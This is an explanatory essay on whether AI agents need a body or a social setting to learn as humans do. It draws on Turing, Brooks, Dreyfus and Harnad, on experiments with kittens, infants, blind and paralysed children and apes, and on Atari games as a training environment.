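# Do AI agents need a body or a society to learn as humans do? Evidence from simple games, robots, children and language models

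## What embodiment and social situatedness mean, and what is claimed for them

Embodied intelligence is the idea that an intelligent system needs a body, or at least gains a great deal from one, because it learns by sensing the world and acting on it. A related idea is that the system also needs a society of other agents who teach it and whom it can copy. Psychologists and philosophers developed both ideas to explain human intelligence. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) took them up because many of their systems have learned without a body or a society, in simple video games or from text alone.

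The British mathematician Alan Turing raised both ideas in a 1948 report called *Intelligent Machinery*. One way to build a thinking machine, Turing wrote, would be to replace every part of a man with machinery, using television cameras, microphones and loudspeakers, and let it roam the countryside and find things out for itself. Turing thought this was probably the "sure" way, but that it was far too slow and the finished machine would still have no contact with food, sex or sport. So Turing proposed a brain almost without a body and listed five fields it could work in: games, the learning of languages, translation, cryptography and mathematics.

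Games and cryptography suited such a brain best because they need little contact with the outside world. Learning languages would be the most impressive of the five, but Turing judged that it depended too much on "sense organs and locomotion" to be feasible. In the same report, Turing made the social point that an isolated man develops no intellectual power, and that a person has to spend the first twenty years or so of life absorbing other people's techniques.

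In *Intelligence Without Reason*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks (1991) interprets Turing's report as setting embodiment aside for technical reasons, because the machines of the 1940s could not support a body. Brooks later ranked the report above Turing's far more famous 1950 paper on the imitation game, according to a blog post by Irving Wladawsky-Berger (2026). Turing's judgment about languages now seems wrong, at least on the surface, because programs have learned to write fluently from text.

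### Four terms

Embodiment means having a physical or simulated body through which an agent senses and acts. Someone learning to ride a bicycle uses a physical body and feels the wobble that follows each turn of the handlebars. When a jointed figure learns to walk inside a physics program, its body is simulated and is governed only by the physics that its programmers wrote.

An agent is situated if it is in an environment that it senses and changes, whether or not it has a body. In *New Approaches to Robotics*, Brooks gives the example of an airline reservation system, which is situated but has no body. It answers thousands of requests a second, and its answers change as its database changes, but it deals with the world only through messages. An industrial spray-painting robot of that period was embodied but not situated. Its arm had to correct for gravity, but it ran through a fixed series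 of motions without sensing the shape of the object in front of it.

Social situatedness means learning among other agents who teach, imitate, compete and share a culture, as when a child learns to tie shoelaces from an older sister. In *Social Situatedness*, the cognitive scientists Jessica Lindblom and Tom Ziemke use the term for the idea that individual intelligence requires a social and cultural setting. This makes the disputed claim part of the definition. It is clearer to define learning among others separately from the claim that it is necessary, because an agent can learn among others without needing to.

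In people, body and culture are hard to separate. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, in *The Current Relevance of Merleau-Ponty's Phenomenology of Embodiment*, borrows the example of a mailbox. Anyone with legs can walk on a floor, but only someone who has learned the custom of mailing letters can use a mailbox to send one, and they must still use a hand to drop the letter in.

Grounding is the link between symbols and the things they stand for. Biting into a lemon gives a person grounding for the word "lemon," but on most accounts, knowing only that the word often appears near "sour" and "yellow" falls short of grounding.

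### How the agents learn

Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over time. The learner is called an agent, and its environment is whatever receives its actions and returns observations and, often, rewards. A simulator is a program that serves as an environment, and old Atari video games are a popular choice. At each step of a game, the agent receives an observation, such as the pixels on the screen, and chooses an action, such as moving left. The game then returns a new observation and a numerical reward, such as the points just scored. The agent's policy is the rule that turns observations into actions, and it is now usually a neural network.

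The agent's aim is to collect reward over the long run, and the usual way to express this is the discounted return:

Gₜ = rₜ₊₁ + γrₜ₊₂ + γ²rₜ₊₃ + …

Here Gₜ is the return from step t onward, each r is the reward at a later step, and γ (gamma) is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. With γ at 0.99, a point scored on the next step counts in full, and one scored 100 steps later counts for about 0.37.

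The policy starts out close to random. In one family of methods, the training algorithm compares the return that followed each action with the return expected from that situation, and makes the better-than-expected actions more likely. In another, the agent learns to estimate the return of every available action and mostly takes the one with the highest estimate. Neither method shows the agent the right move. The agent's actions also determine what it sees next, so an agent that explores too little may never reach the part of a game where it can score points.

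A language model instead learns by predicting text. Its developers split a huge body of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and feed the network the beginning of a passage. The network assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The training program then computes a penalty, the negative natural logarithm of the probability the network gave to the token that actually came next. The penalty is about 0.69 for a probability of 0.5 and about 4.6 for a probability of 0.01. An algorithm adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to reduce the penalty, and repeats this over enormous quantities of text. To write, the model picks a token according to its probabilities, adds it to the passage and predicts again.

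In this first stage, the network's output does not affect the text it receives next, so the model is not situated. Developers often add reinforcement learning afterwards. The model writes an answer, a person or a program scores it, and the score serves as the reward. This gives the model a limited environment. A model that runs code and reads the error messages is situated in much the same way as the reservation system.

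At a 2022 Santa Fe Institute workshop, summarized in *Embodied, Situated, and Grounded Intelligence* (Millhouse, Moses and Mitchell, 2022), the linguist Chris Potts compared two models that learn chess. One sees a large collection of games only as sequences, with no explicit statement of the rules or of what counts as winning. The other gets a set of possible actions, example games, practice games against itself and a reward. Potts thought the first could probably learn a great deal from the sequences, though it might also need some minimal reward signal.

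### Skill, robots and symbols

Arguments for the body's role in learning come from several sources and do not all support the same conclusion. Dreyfus (2002), in *Intelligence without representation*, begins with how adults acquire a skill. A novice driver follows a rule, such as shifting to second gear at ten miles an hour. With some practice, the driver also listens to the engine, whose sounds no instructor can adequately describe. Later, the driver has to decide what deserves attention and feels responsible when things go wrong. The expert slows down for an off-ramp without calculating. Dreyfus, following the French philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty, concludes that experience changes what the driver notices and how the driver responds, rather than accumulating in the mind as stored descriptions.

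This matters for machines because any two situations are alike in indefinitely many ways, so a neural network may generalize from its examples in ways no human would. Dreyfus suggests that people generalize alike because they share a brain structure, because their bodies bring them into contact with the same things in a similar order (whatever is within reach gets noticed early and often), and because similar outcomes satisfy them. In reinforcement learning, by contrast, a researcher decides what counts as success. Dreyfus thinks the odds against a disembodied network generalizing as people do are "overwhelming".

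That claim is about what is likely, and about learning to cope in the human world. It gives little reason to expect a network to fail at tasks that do not depend on human judgments of similarity. It also leaves open the possibility that a network could learn those judgments second hand, from what people with bodies have written, and this gap looks larger today than it did in 2002.

Brooks approached embodiment as an engineer. The robot Shakey, which researchers at the Stanford Research Institute built around 1970, turned camera images into a logical description of its surroundings, used that description to plan its actions, and then moved. Shakey worked because its builders had prepared the rooms, with carefully lit walls of one color, dark baseboards and a few large painted blocks. Brooks instead proposed building robots from layers of simple behaviors, each of which connects sensors directly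 to motors. In a robot named Allen, one layer used sonar to keep clear of people and obstacles, while a higher layer picked somewhere to go. Brooks argued that a complete internal model of the world is impossible to obtain, and that a robot can act competently without one.

Allen supports the second half of that argument well, at least for moving around a room, but it is no evidence that intelligence needs a robot. Brooks's own survey of the new approach includes Pengi, a program with no physical body that played a video game. In *Intelligence without Robots*, a reply to Brooks, the computer scientist Oren Etzioni argued that robots are neither necessary nor sufficient, even for researchers who want complete agents in real environments. Operating systems and databases are real environments too, and experiments in them cost less. This is a strong objection to requiring a body, but Etzioni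 concedes that an agent should be situated.

The third source concerns meaning. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, the psychologist Stevan Harnad (1990) asks how anyone could learn Chinese as a first language from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, where every entry leads only to other entries. A program that manipulates symbols purely by their shapes is in the same position, and its output has meaning only for the people who read it. Harnad proposes that learners start with the senses. They form sensory images of things, learn which features reliably tell a horse from a mule or a donkey, and attach the name "horse" to whatever has those features. On this view, a basic stock of words has to be learned through contact with the world, and further words can then be learned from descriptions. A learner who can recognize horses and stripes needs only the phrase "striped horse" to learn "zebra."

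Harnad was writing about programs that follow explicit symbolic rules, but *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) notes that an analogous problem arises for models that learn only from text. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that these models get around the problem without solving it, because people have already given meaning to the text they learn from. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the field remains deeply divided over whether the models understand what they read and write.

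In *Language Writ Large*, Harnad (2024) admits he is surprised by what ChatGPT can do, but maintains that it lacks direct sensorimotor grounding, meaning a connection between its words and their objects through sensing and moving. Both claims can be true, but anyone who accepts both can no longer use the lack of grounding to predict which tasks a model will fail.

### Vygotsky and the social claim

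The social claim goes back to the Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky, who worked in the 1920s and early 1930s. As Lindblom and Ziemke describe it, his central idea was that each of a child's higher mental functions appears twice, first between people and only later within the child. Vygotsky's example was pointing. An infant reaches for an object and cannot get it, and an adult takes the reach for a request and helps. The infant comes to understand the movement as a request only after the adult does, and then begins to direct it at the adult instead of the object, so the failed grasp becomes a gesture.

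Vygotsky also described a "zone of proximal development," the distance between what a child can solve alone and what the child can solve with help. Teaching works inside that zone, and a child cannot imitate a solution too far beyond it. Vygotsky believed that only humans have such a zone, but evidence from Kanzi, a young bonobo, counts against this. Kanzi was present while researchers tried to teach his mother to communicate with symbols, and he picked up the skill without being trained. He learned to use about 240 signs and did much better than she did. Critics also object that Vygotsky's experiments neglected physical maturation. Vygotsky died at 37 and left the theory as an outline.

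Some roboticists hoped that a humanoid robot could grow up as a child does, with human caregivers. Brooks's laboratory built one such robot, Cog, which learned to point by matching arm positions to camera positions over many trials. It did this without human supervision, so no adult's response ever gave the gesture its meaning. Lindblom and Ziemke doubt that interaction with caregivers would have been enough. They cite Vygotsky's remark that culture "creates nothing" and only alters what nature supplies. In their view, a society may be necessary for a mind, but the learner must also be of the right kind.

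### Three claims and two goals

People who say that intelligence needs a body or a society may be making any of three claims. The in-principle claim is that no system without one could be intelligent. Lindblom and Ziemke report that many researchers hold something close to this about situatedness, for both natural and artificial systems. The claim is hard to test because, although a single intelligent system with neither a body nor a society would refute it, its defenders can always deny that the system is intelligent. The developmental claim is that humans need a body and a society to develop their intelligence. Vygotsky's theory is an example, and studies of children are the natural evidence. The practical claim is that a body or a society is not strictly necessary but helps a system learn with less experience, more broadly or in a more human-like way. Dreyfus's argument about the odds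 fits best here. Researchers can test the practical claim by comparing learners with and without a body, or with and without company, and measuring how much experience each needs and how well its skills carry over to new situations.

The Santa Fe participants divided along these lines. Millhouse and colleagues found that participants generally agreed that having a body and a surrounding world plays a large part in human development, but disagreed about what follows for AI. They agreed more often on what would be useful in practice than on what is necessary in principle. One dispute was about training an AI system on recordings of everything that infants see and hear. Some participants were optimistic about this. The psychologist Linda Smith thought it might work, but that the system might lack an infant's general capacity to learn. Others argued that a learner has to intervene in the world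 to test its ideas about cause and effect. If the optimists are right, a body mostly provides data, which someone else's body can collect.

Whether a learner needs a body or a society also depends on the goal. The goal may be human-like learning, which means becoming skilled from roughly the kind and amount of experience a person gets and generalizing as people do, or it may be capable AI, which means getting good results by any route. A program trained on more text than a person could read in many lifetimes may be very capable, but its success is little evidence of how a child learns to talk. Likewise, proof that children need to crawl and grasp to learn would not show that machines do.

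Cases of paralysis discussed at the workshop count against some of these claims but not others. The philosopher Kenneth Aizawa described patients who receive drugs that block the signals from nerves to muscles. They cannot move, yet they stay conscious and can think roughly as well as before. Another participant mentioned people with locked-in syndrome, some of whom have written whole books by blinking. Such cases count heavily against the view that thinking consists of a continuous exchange between body and world. They don't count against the developmental claim, because these patients had moved and talked for years before they were paralyzed. They don't count against the practical claim either, because they include no comparison of how easily people learn. Even the in-principle claim can still be defended. The philosopher Lisa Miracchi replied that outside factors may help determine what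 a thought is about even when the thinker cannot move. No patient can test that version of the claim, because the test requires a system that has never had a body.

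## How animals and children learn from moving and from other people

Paralyzed adults can't show what a growing mind needs, so the evidence has to come from young learners, ideally in pairs that differ in only one respect. Such pairs are easier to arrange with animals than with children, and the best-known experiment used kittens.

### Kittens on a carousel

In *Movement-Produced Stimulation in the Development of Visually Guided Behavior*, the psychologists Richard Held and Alan Hein (1963) wanted to separate seeing the view change from causing it to change. They used ten pairs of kittens, most of which lived in darkness outside the experiment, and put each pair in a lit, striped drum for three hours a day. A bar across the drum turned on a central post. At one end, a kitten in a harness walked freely. At the other, its partner sat in a box that kept its feet off the floor. Whenever the first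 kitten walked or turned, the apparatus moved the second in the same way, so both saw nearly the same sights.

Held and Hein then tested the kittens on a visual cliff, a sheet of glass with a patterned surface just beneath one half and a similar surface far below the other. The kittens that had walked always stepped down on the shallow side, while those that had ridden went to either side, as if they could not tell the difference. After two days of running free in a lit room, the riders passed the same test.

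Held's explanation was that an animal that moves itself can match each command to its muscles with the change in view that follows. In a stable room the same movement always has the same visual result, so the animal can learn the relation. An animal that is carried sees the view change without having given a command. *Rediscovering Richard Held* (Bermejo, Hüg and Di Paolo, 2020) describes how Held also tested this idea on adults. People looked at their own hands through a prism that shifted everything sideways. They learned to correct for the shift when they moved the hand themselves, but not when an experimenter moved it. People who walked around wearing prisms also adapted, while people who rode in a wheelchair did not. Even those who controlled the wheelchair failed to adapt, so choosing where to go was not enough. Held's group concluded that the feedback has to come from the behavior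 that needs correcting, which in this case was walking.

Other laboratories had trouble repeating these results, especially those of the kitten experiment. Some found that passive movement worked as well as active movement, and a few found that people could adapt without moving at all. The psychologist Richard Walk and colleagues suspected that the passive kittens had paid less attention to their surroundings. They raised kittens that could not walk around in the light but had something to hold their interest. Some watched toy cars race around a track, and others could drive a go-cart by lifting their heads to close a switch. Both groups later told the deep side of the cliff from the shallow side, but kittens that had similar exposure to light and nothing to engage them did not.

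The kittens that watched toy cars are harder for Held to explain than the kittens that drove go-carts, because the drivers at least controlled when they moved. *The role of locomotion in psychological development* (Anderson, Campos and colleagues, 2013) quotes Walk's view that the function of motor activity "seems to be mainly that of properly directing attention."

In another experiment, Held's group had let each kitten use one eye while it walked and the other while it rode. The kitten handled the cliff well with the eye it had used for walking but failed with the other, so it cannot simply have been timid or generally unwilling to move in response to what it saw. But it may still have looked around less while riding, so the experiment does not answer that objection.

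*Where Is the Action in Perception?* (2020) raises another possibility, that the passive kittens saw exactly what the active kittens saw and had only missed the chance to connect sights with movements. The cliff test measures where a kitten steps, so it cannot distinguish a kitten that does not see the drop from one that sees it but has not learned how to respond.

Bermejo and colleagues rank three possible conclusions from weakest to strongest. Self-generated movement might make perceptual learning easier, be a necessary cause of it, or be part of what such learning is. These roughly match the practical, developmental and in-principle claims. By the 1970s, most researchers on adaptation had settled on the weakest conclusion, but Bermejo and colleagues favor the strongest. They also point out that being active is a matter of degree, since an animal can start a movement, control it or only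 monitor it, and a kitten that cannot walk may still turn its head to follow a toy car.

The experiments are good evidence that an engaged learner gets more from the same scene than a bored passenger does, but much weaker evidence that the learner must walk. The difference matters for teaching a learner from someone else's experience, as researchers have since tried to do by training models on recordings from one child's head camera.

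### What crawling and walking teach

Researchers can't raise children in the dark for an experiment, but they can compare babies of the same age who have had different amounts of practice, because babies start to crawl and walk at different ages. Babies practise walking a lot. In *How Do You Learn to Walk?*, Karen Adolph and colleagues (2012) recorded infants between 12 and 19 months old at free play and counted an average of 2,368 steps and 17 falls an hour. At that rate, an infant active for six hours a day would take about 14,000 steps and fall about 100 times. The infants walked in short bursts along winding paths, often too briefly or irregularly to settle into a steady gait.

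It is not immediately obvious why a baby who crawls well would start to walk. *The Costs and Benefits of Development* (Adolph and Tamis-LeMonda, 2014) compares experienced crawlers with babies of the same age who have just begun to walk. The figures for movement come from 12-month-olds and those for objects from 13-month-olds.

| Average per hour | Experienced crawlers | New walkers |
|---|---|---|
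| Steps | 636 | 1,456 |
| Distance | 100 m | 297 m |
| Falls | 17 | 32 |
| Trips to fetch a distant object | 4 | 12 |
| Times carrying an object | 6 | 43 |

The new walkers fall almost twice as often as the crawlers, but the difference disappears once the researchers account for how much and how far each group moves. Head-mounted cameras and eye trackers show that walkers also see more. A crawling baby mostly sees the floor in front of its hands, while a walking baby sees the whole room, including its mother's face.

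Some of what babies learn applies only to one way of moving. Experienced crawlers can judge to within about two degrees whether a slope is too steep to crawl down headfirst, but the same babies lose this caution when they start to walk. New walkers stepped over the edge of a 50-degree slope on 75% of trials, and an experimenter had to catch them. Babies seem to learn what their own body can do in a particular posture, since general knowledge about slopes should have carried over to walking. This is some of the best evidence that the details of a body shape what a child learns.

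Crawling also changes how babies react to heights. New crawlers will go over the edge of a bed, but their mothers report that within two to four weeks they avoid drop-offs, and tests on the visual cliff show the same shift. Better depth perception can't explain the change, because babies can see the difference in depth before they crawl. When an adult lowers six-month-olds who cannot yet crawl toward the shallow side of the cliff, they stretch out their arms to meet the surface. They don't do this over the deep side, yet they land there happily. Falls don't explain the change either, because babies who have fallen more are little or no more careful.

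Anderson and colleagues trace the change to optic flow, the streaming of the scene past the eyes as a person moves. A carried baby may face any direction, so the streaming has no regular relation to the baby's direction of travel. A crawling baby looks where it is going, so the floor and walls stream past at the edges of its vision whenever it moves forward. The baby comes to rely on this streaming to keep its balance. At the edge of a drop, the nearest surfaces are suddenly far away, so the streaming almost stops while the inner ear and muscles still signal movement. On this account, the mismatch makes heights unpleasant.

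To test the idea, members of the same research group let some babies who could not yet crawl drive a small motorized cart by pulling a joystick, while a control group got no such practice. The researchers then put all the babies in a "moving room," an enclosure with sliding side walls. The babies who had driven the cart swayed with the walls more than the others did. Their heart rates also showed more sign of alarm when someone lowered them over the deep side of the cliff, but only to the extent that they had become sensitive to the moving walls.

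This is strong evidence that moving under one's own control can cause the change, because the researchers decided which babies would get the practice. It is weaker evidence that limbs matter, since the babies drove by sitting in a seat and pulling a stick. *Do Balance Demands Induce Shifts in Visual Proprioception in Crawling Infants?* (2019) notes that the carts also demand very little balance, and suggests that repeatedly experiencing movement and optic flow together may sometimes be enough. A few babies in the control group were also sensitive to the walls and wary of the drop, so these responses must be able to develop in other ways too.

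Babies who crawl also tend to be better at finding hidden objects. In a classic task, an adult hides a toy several times in one spot and then, as the baby watches, hides it in another. Babies of eight or nine months often keep looking in the first spot. Among babies aged eight and a half months, 76% of those who had crawled or used a wheeled walker for at least nine weeks searched correctly after a three-second delay, compared with 13% of those who could not yet get around. Babies who dragged themselves along on their bellies did no better than those who could not get around, perhaps because the effort left them little attention for anything else.

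Seven infants with spina bifida, a condition of the spine that can delay crawling, found a hidden toy on 14% of trials before they could crawl and on 64% afterwards. But they were also getting older, and Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that nobody had yet shown that crawling caused the improvement. The cart experiment did provide that kind of evidence for heights.

One experiment with older children suggests that deciding where to go matters more than using one's legs. Children of four to six got to know a room with objects placed around it. Some walked on their own, some walked while an adult led them, some sat in a wheelchair that an adult pushed, and some sat in the wheelchair but told the adult where to go. Those who walked alone and those who gave directions later did best at finding the objects. Deciding where to go may also have been what mattered for the kittens in the go-cart.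 The prism experiments came out differently, but adjusting a step is a different problem from remembering a room. Anderson and colleagues conclude that getting around may not be strictly necessary for any of these changes, but is how nearly every baby gets the experiences that produce them.

### Children who cannot see or walk

If a particular sense or limb were indispensable, children who lack it should have lasting gaps in what they know. People blind from birth are an obvious test, because so much of language is about sight. In *Language and Experience* (1985), Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman studied a blind girl they called Kelli, who used the words "look" and "see" by about age three. When an experimenter told her to look up, she kept her head still and reached upward, while sighted children wearing blindfolds tipped their heads back. For Kelli, looking meant exploring with her hands,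 which she distinguished from merely touching. She also learned that color words apply to physical objects and not to ideas, and that she had to ask a sighted person what color something was.

Blind adults learn a lot about color without seeing it, presumably much of it from conversation. In *Shared Understanding of Color among Sighted and Blind Adults*, Judy Kim and colleagues (2021) found that blind people were less likely than sighted people to agree on the usual color of a particular object, but reasoned about color in much the same way. Both groups judged that two pieces of the same kind of fruit were likely to match in color and that two cars were not, and they gave similar explanations of why things have the colors they do.

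This is close to what Harnad's account of grounding would predict. Blind speakers learn many words through touch, hearing and movement, and they can use those words to understand color. Their knowledge of color counts against the idea that each concept must be learned through a particular sense. It doesn't settle whether a learner with no senses could do the same, since that learner would have no words learned through the senses to build on.

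Spinal muscular atrophy (SMA), a genetic disease that destroys the spinal nerve cells that control the muscles, provides a similar test for movement. Children with the intermediate form, type 2, can usually sit but never crawl or walk. *Self-locomotion and spatial language and spatial cognition* (Oudgenoeg-Paz and Rivière, 2014) describes three experiments with such children, aged about 20 months to three years, who had never driven a motorized wheelchair either. In the first, an adult hid an object under one of several cups on a tray and turned the tray halfway around. Twelve children with SMA found the object as often as healthy children of the same age. In the second, children had to follow an object that moved out of sight, and fourteen children with SMA did better than the healthy group. In the third, French-speaking children with SMA understood words for spatial relations as well as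 other children did and used them more successfully, especially the difficult pair "in front of" and "behind."

The first of these results is weaker than it looks. In earlier research on infants, crawling helped babies find a toy after someone moved them around the table, but made no difference when someone turned the table instead. A lack of crawling therefore ought not to affect how children do with a turning tray. The children were also much older than the babies in the crawling studies. They might have been behind at nine months and caught up by two and a half, and no one had followed them to find out. The experiments do establish that a child can acquire good spatial knowledge, and the words for it, without ever having moved around alone.

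Children with type 1, the most severe form, may never hold up their heads or speak intelligibly. Zappa, LoMauro and colleagues (2021), in *Intellectual abilities, language comprehension, speech, and motor function in children*, reviewed the records of 22 such children aged 3 to 11. An examiner had pointed to each possible answer in turn, and the children signaled yes or no with any movement they could make, such as raising their eyebrows. Their median IQ on a visual puzzle test was 120. Thirteen also finished a grammar test, and their median score was exactly average for their age. The study left out children who had no reliable way of signaling yes and no.

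Some children with the disease do less well. *Cognitive impairment in children with 5q-associated spinal muscular atrophy type 1* (2024) reports two who had significant cognitive impairment as well as severe paralysis and no speech. It suggests that the lack of movement and speech may have contributed, though two cases cannot show that it did. *Communicative Development Inventories (CDIs) in etiologically diverse developmental conditions* (2026) summarizes a study of Italian babies with type 1 in which 81% had normal comprehension at eight months. Many more children with cerebral palsy have serious trouble with language, but cerebral palsy results from damage to the developing brain, so it is hard to tell how much of the trouble comes from being unable to move.

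Oudgenoeg-Paz and Rivière offer two explanations for the performance of the children with type 2. One is that they watch their surroundings more closely than other children do. The other is social. Children who cannot fetch a toy have to ask an adult for it, and it helps to be able to say exactly where the toy is, so they may explore a room partly by talking.

### Live speakers and recordings

Moving also helps ordinary children by changing what other people say to them. Babies who can walk carry toys over to their mothers, while crawlers mostly hold a toy up and wait. Adolph and Tamis-LeMonda report that mothers answer a baby who holds up a toy with remarks like "Thank you," but often tell a baby who brings them one what to do with it, such as "Throw the ball." Mothers also give such instructions to the occasional crawler who brings them a toy.

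The best-known test of whether babies need a live person to learn from used the sounds of speech. Young infants can tell apart consonants from many languages, but towards the end of their first year they get worse at distinctions that the language they hear doesn't use. Patricia Kuhl, Feng-Ming Tsao and Huei-Mei Liu (2003), in *Foreign-Language Experience in Infancy*, tried to prevent this decline in nine-month-old American babies. Over four weeks, sixteen babies had 12 sessions of about 25 minutes in which native Mandarin speakers read to them and played with them. Another sixteen had the same number of sessions in English. The researchers then trained the babies to turn their heads when a repeated syllable changed, and tested them on two Mandarin consonants that English speakers find hard to distinguish. After about five hours of Mandarin, the first group did better than the English group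 and about as well as babies in Taiwan who had heard the language all their lives.

In a second experiment, other babies got the same speakers, material and schedule, but from a recording. Some saw and heard the recording and others only heard it. Neither group learned to tell the Mandarin consonants apart, even though the recordings contained the information about the sounds.

Unlike a recording, a live speaker is physically present, looks where the baby looks, and responds to what the baby does. The babies also paid more attention to the live speakers, so Walk's explanation for the kittens could apply here too. Later work on video has separated some of these possibilities. In *Skype Me!*, Sarah Roseberry, Kathy Hirsh-Pasek and Roberta Golinkoff (2014) taught new verbs to children between 24 and 30 months old. Some were taught by an adult in the room, some by an adult on a video call, and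 some by a recording of an adult on a video call with another child. The last group resembles the passive kittens, because they saw a real conversation that someone else was having. The children learned the verbs in person and on the call, but not from the recording. This suggests that two-year-olds can learn verbs from a responsive partner who isn't in the room.

Nine-month-olds may learn speech sounds from video better when another baby is with them. In *Two Are Better Than One*, Sarah Lytle, Adrian Garcia-Sierra and Patricia Kuhl (2018) let babies start short Mandarin videos by touching a screen, either alone or with another baby. Recordings of brain activity suggested that the babies in pairs had begun to distinguish the Mandarin sounds, while the babies on their own had not. Both groups controlled the video, so control alone was not enough. The other baby knew no Mandarin, so it could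 not have taught the sounds. Company may simply make babies more alert, which is a real benefit but a less interesting one than we would expect from a theory of social learning.

Dubova (2022), in *Building Human-Like Communicative Intelligence*, argues that to acquire language, children need rich surroundings that include other people and that they can influence. The Mandarin experiments fit this well, although they concern small groups and one early step in language learning. Dubova also recommends that language-learning machines develop their motor abilities gradually, as children do. This may help machines, but the children with SMA show that a child can learn to talk about space without most of that motor development.

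### What children get from other people

Comparing children with apes is one way to test whether children are unusually good at learning from others. In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, Esther Herrmann and colleagues (2007) gave the same tests to 105 children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. Some tests were about the physical world, such as following a reward as it moved between cups or choosing the larger of two amounts. Others were social, such as copying a way of opening a tube or using a person's pointing to find food. On the physical tests, the children and chimpanzees got about 68% right and the orangutans 59%. On the social tests, the children got about 74% right and both kinds of ape about half that.

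Herrmann and colleagues concluded that humans have evolved special skills for learning from their culture, which then help them learn everything else. The results support this, because a general advantage in intelligence should have shown up on the physical tests too. However, the children had grown up in human families and the apes in sanctuaries, and humans ran all the tests. Jamie Russell and colleagues (2011), in *The Role of Socio-Communicative Rearing Environments*, later tested apes that people had raised with a great deal of communication. These apes outperformed apes from ordinary zoos and laboratories, especially on communication, and scored about as well as Herrmann's children. Kanzi, the bonobo who picked up symbols while people were teaching his mother, also fits this pattern, so some of the gap comes from upbringing. Even so, no ape has learned to speak as a child does, however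 people raised it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI risk, takes such differences between species as evidence of how much evolution has built into the human brain.

Children copy other people even when they could do better by themselves. Victoria Horner and Andrew Whiten (2005), in *Causal Knowledge and Imitation/Emulation Switching*, showed young chimpanzees and three- and four-year-old children how to get a reward out of a box. The demonstrator first pushed a stick into a hole in the top, which did nothing, and then used the stick through an opening in the front to get the reward. When the box was opaque, both species copied both steps. When the box was transparent and they could see that the first step was useless, the chimpanzees mostly skipped it, but the children still copied it.

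The children were less efficient than the chimpanzees in that experiment, but copying every step can be sensible, because people learn many useful practices without being able to see how they work. Someone learning to prepare a poisonous root for eating can't tell which step removes the poison, so it is safer to copy them all, even if some are useless.

Children are also selective in how they learn from other people. *Socially intelligent machines that learn from humans and help humans learn* (Gweon, Fan and Kim, 2023) describes experiments in which an adult shows a child one thing that a complicated toy can do. If the adult seems to know all about the toy, the child explores it less afterwards, apparently reasoning that a helpful expert would have shown any other functions. If the adult is unfamiliar with the toy or has to stop partway through, the child explores more. Children also adjust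 their own teaching to what the learner knows. When only three of a toy's 20 buttons play music, they press all 20 for a learner who knows nothing about the toy, but only those three for a learner who already knows that most of the buttons do nothing.

A good teacher chooses examples with the learner in mind, and a learner who realizes this can draw conclusions that the examples alone would not justify. Gweon and colleagues note that this can greatly reduce the number of examples a learner needs. This is the clearest support here for the practical claim about society, and solitary play cannot provide the same benefit.

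### Children who grew up in isolation

Testing the social claim directly would mean raising a child without company, which would be monstrous. A few children have, however, been raised in near isolation. The best-documented case is Genie, whom Los Angeles authorities found in 1970, when she was 13. Her father had kept her in a room since before she was two, often tied to a chair, and punished her for making noise. After she was found, she learned many words but never mastered ordinary English grammar.

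The case of Genie, a girl who grew up isolated, can't prove that children need other people or that they must learn language before a certain age, though people often cite it as proof of one or the other. She was also malnourished and beaten, had almost nothing to look at and could hardly move, and she may have had a disability from birth. Her case therefore can't separate the effects of isolation from those of being unable to move around.

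Studies of children in orphanages provide better evidence, because researchers have been able to use random assignment. In *Cognitive Recovery in Socially Deprived Young Children*, Charles Nelson and colleagues (2007) studied 136 young children in institutions in Bucharest. They chose half at random to go to foster families, while the rest continued to receive the usual care, so the two groups were probably similar to begin with. At four and a half, the foster children had an average IQ of 81, compared with 73 for the others, and children who had moved earlier tended to do better. But besides company, a foster family may also provide more toys, more space and better food, and the experiment can't show how much each contributed.

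Deaf children whose hearing parents don't sign are a cleaner case in one respect, because they can see, run around and play with families who love them, but lack a language they can perceive. Many of them invent gestures with some consistent structure, but not a full language. In Nicaragua, deaf children who had grown up this way came together in new schools from the late 1970s. Ann Senghas, Sotaro Kita and Asli Özyürek (2004), in *Children Creating Core Properties of Language*, describe how the children developed a shared sign language that became more systematic as younger children joined and learned it from older ones. No adult taught them this language, so the children clearly contributed a lot themselves, but they needed one another to create it.

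The evidence that children need contact with other people to develop is stronger than the evidence that they need any particular sense or limb. Blind children learn to talk about seeing, and children who have never crawled learn to talk about where things are. Helen Keller lost her sight and hearing at 19 months and learned English from a teacher who spelled words into her hand. In each case, other people helped supply what the missing sense or movement would have provided, and there is no good record of a child who acquired a full language without anyone to share it with. The comparison is slightly uneven, though, because a child who loses one sense or the use of their legs can still perceive and act in other ways, while an isolated child loses all human contact. No one has ever observed a child who could neither sense nor move at all, so having some kind of body may be just as necessary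 for human development as having company.

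## Atari games as training environments

A program can learn without a body or other people, while every child grows up with both. An agent that learns an Atari game usually starts with a neural network with random weights, and its only contact with the world is a screen, a joystick and a score. If it learns the game well, that kind of learning doesn't require a body or a society. If it learns badly, the game may offer too little to learn from, but there are other possible reasons.

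The Atari 2600 was a home console released in 1977, with more than 500 games. Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues (2012), in *The Arcade Learning Environment*, turned these games into a common test for AI. Their software, usually called ALE, connects an agent to an emulator, a program that imitates the console. Each observation is one screen, 160 pixels wide and 210 high. The joystick has three positions on each of its two axes, and the player either presses the button or doesn't, so there are 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 actions. The reward is usually the change in the score since the last frame. An episode starts when the software resets the game and ends when the game is over. Researchers can also save the complete state of the console and return to it later.

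Bellemare and colleagues favored Atari games because the games vary a lot, people enjoy them, and their designers knew nothing about the agents that would later play them. They also suggested tuning an agent on a few games and then testing it on others. However, a higher score did not always mean better play. In Tennis, a program that did nothing scored higher than the agents that learned, because a player who doesn't serve never loses a point.

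The ALE emulator waits for the agent to choose a move, whereas a real console draws 60 frames a second whether or not the player is ready. ALE is therefore not a real-time environment, meaning one that keeps changing while the agent decides, and an agent isn't penalised for thinking slowly. One program in the 2012 paper planned ahead by trying out moves in the emulator, and took about 15 seconds over each choice. It made 3,600 choices in a five-minute game, so a full game would take about 15 hours. This program scored 290,700 in the game Asterix, while the best learning agent scored 987. A robot at a physical console has to keep up with the game and also deal with delays and wear.

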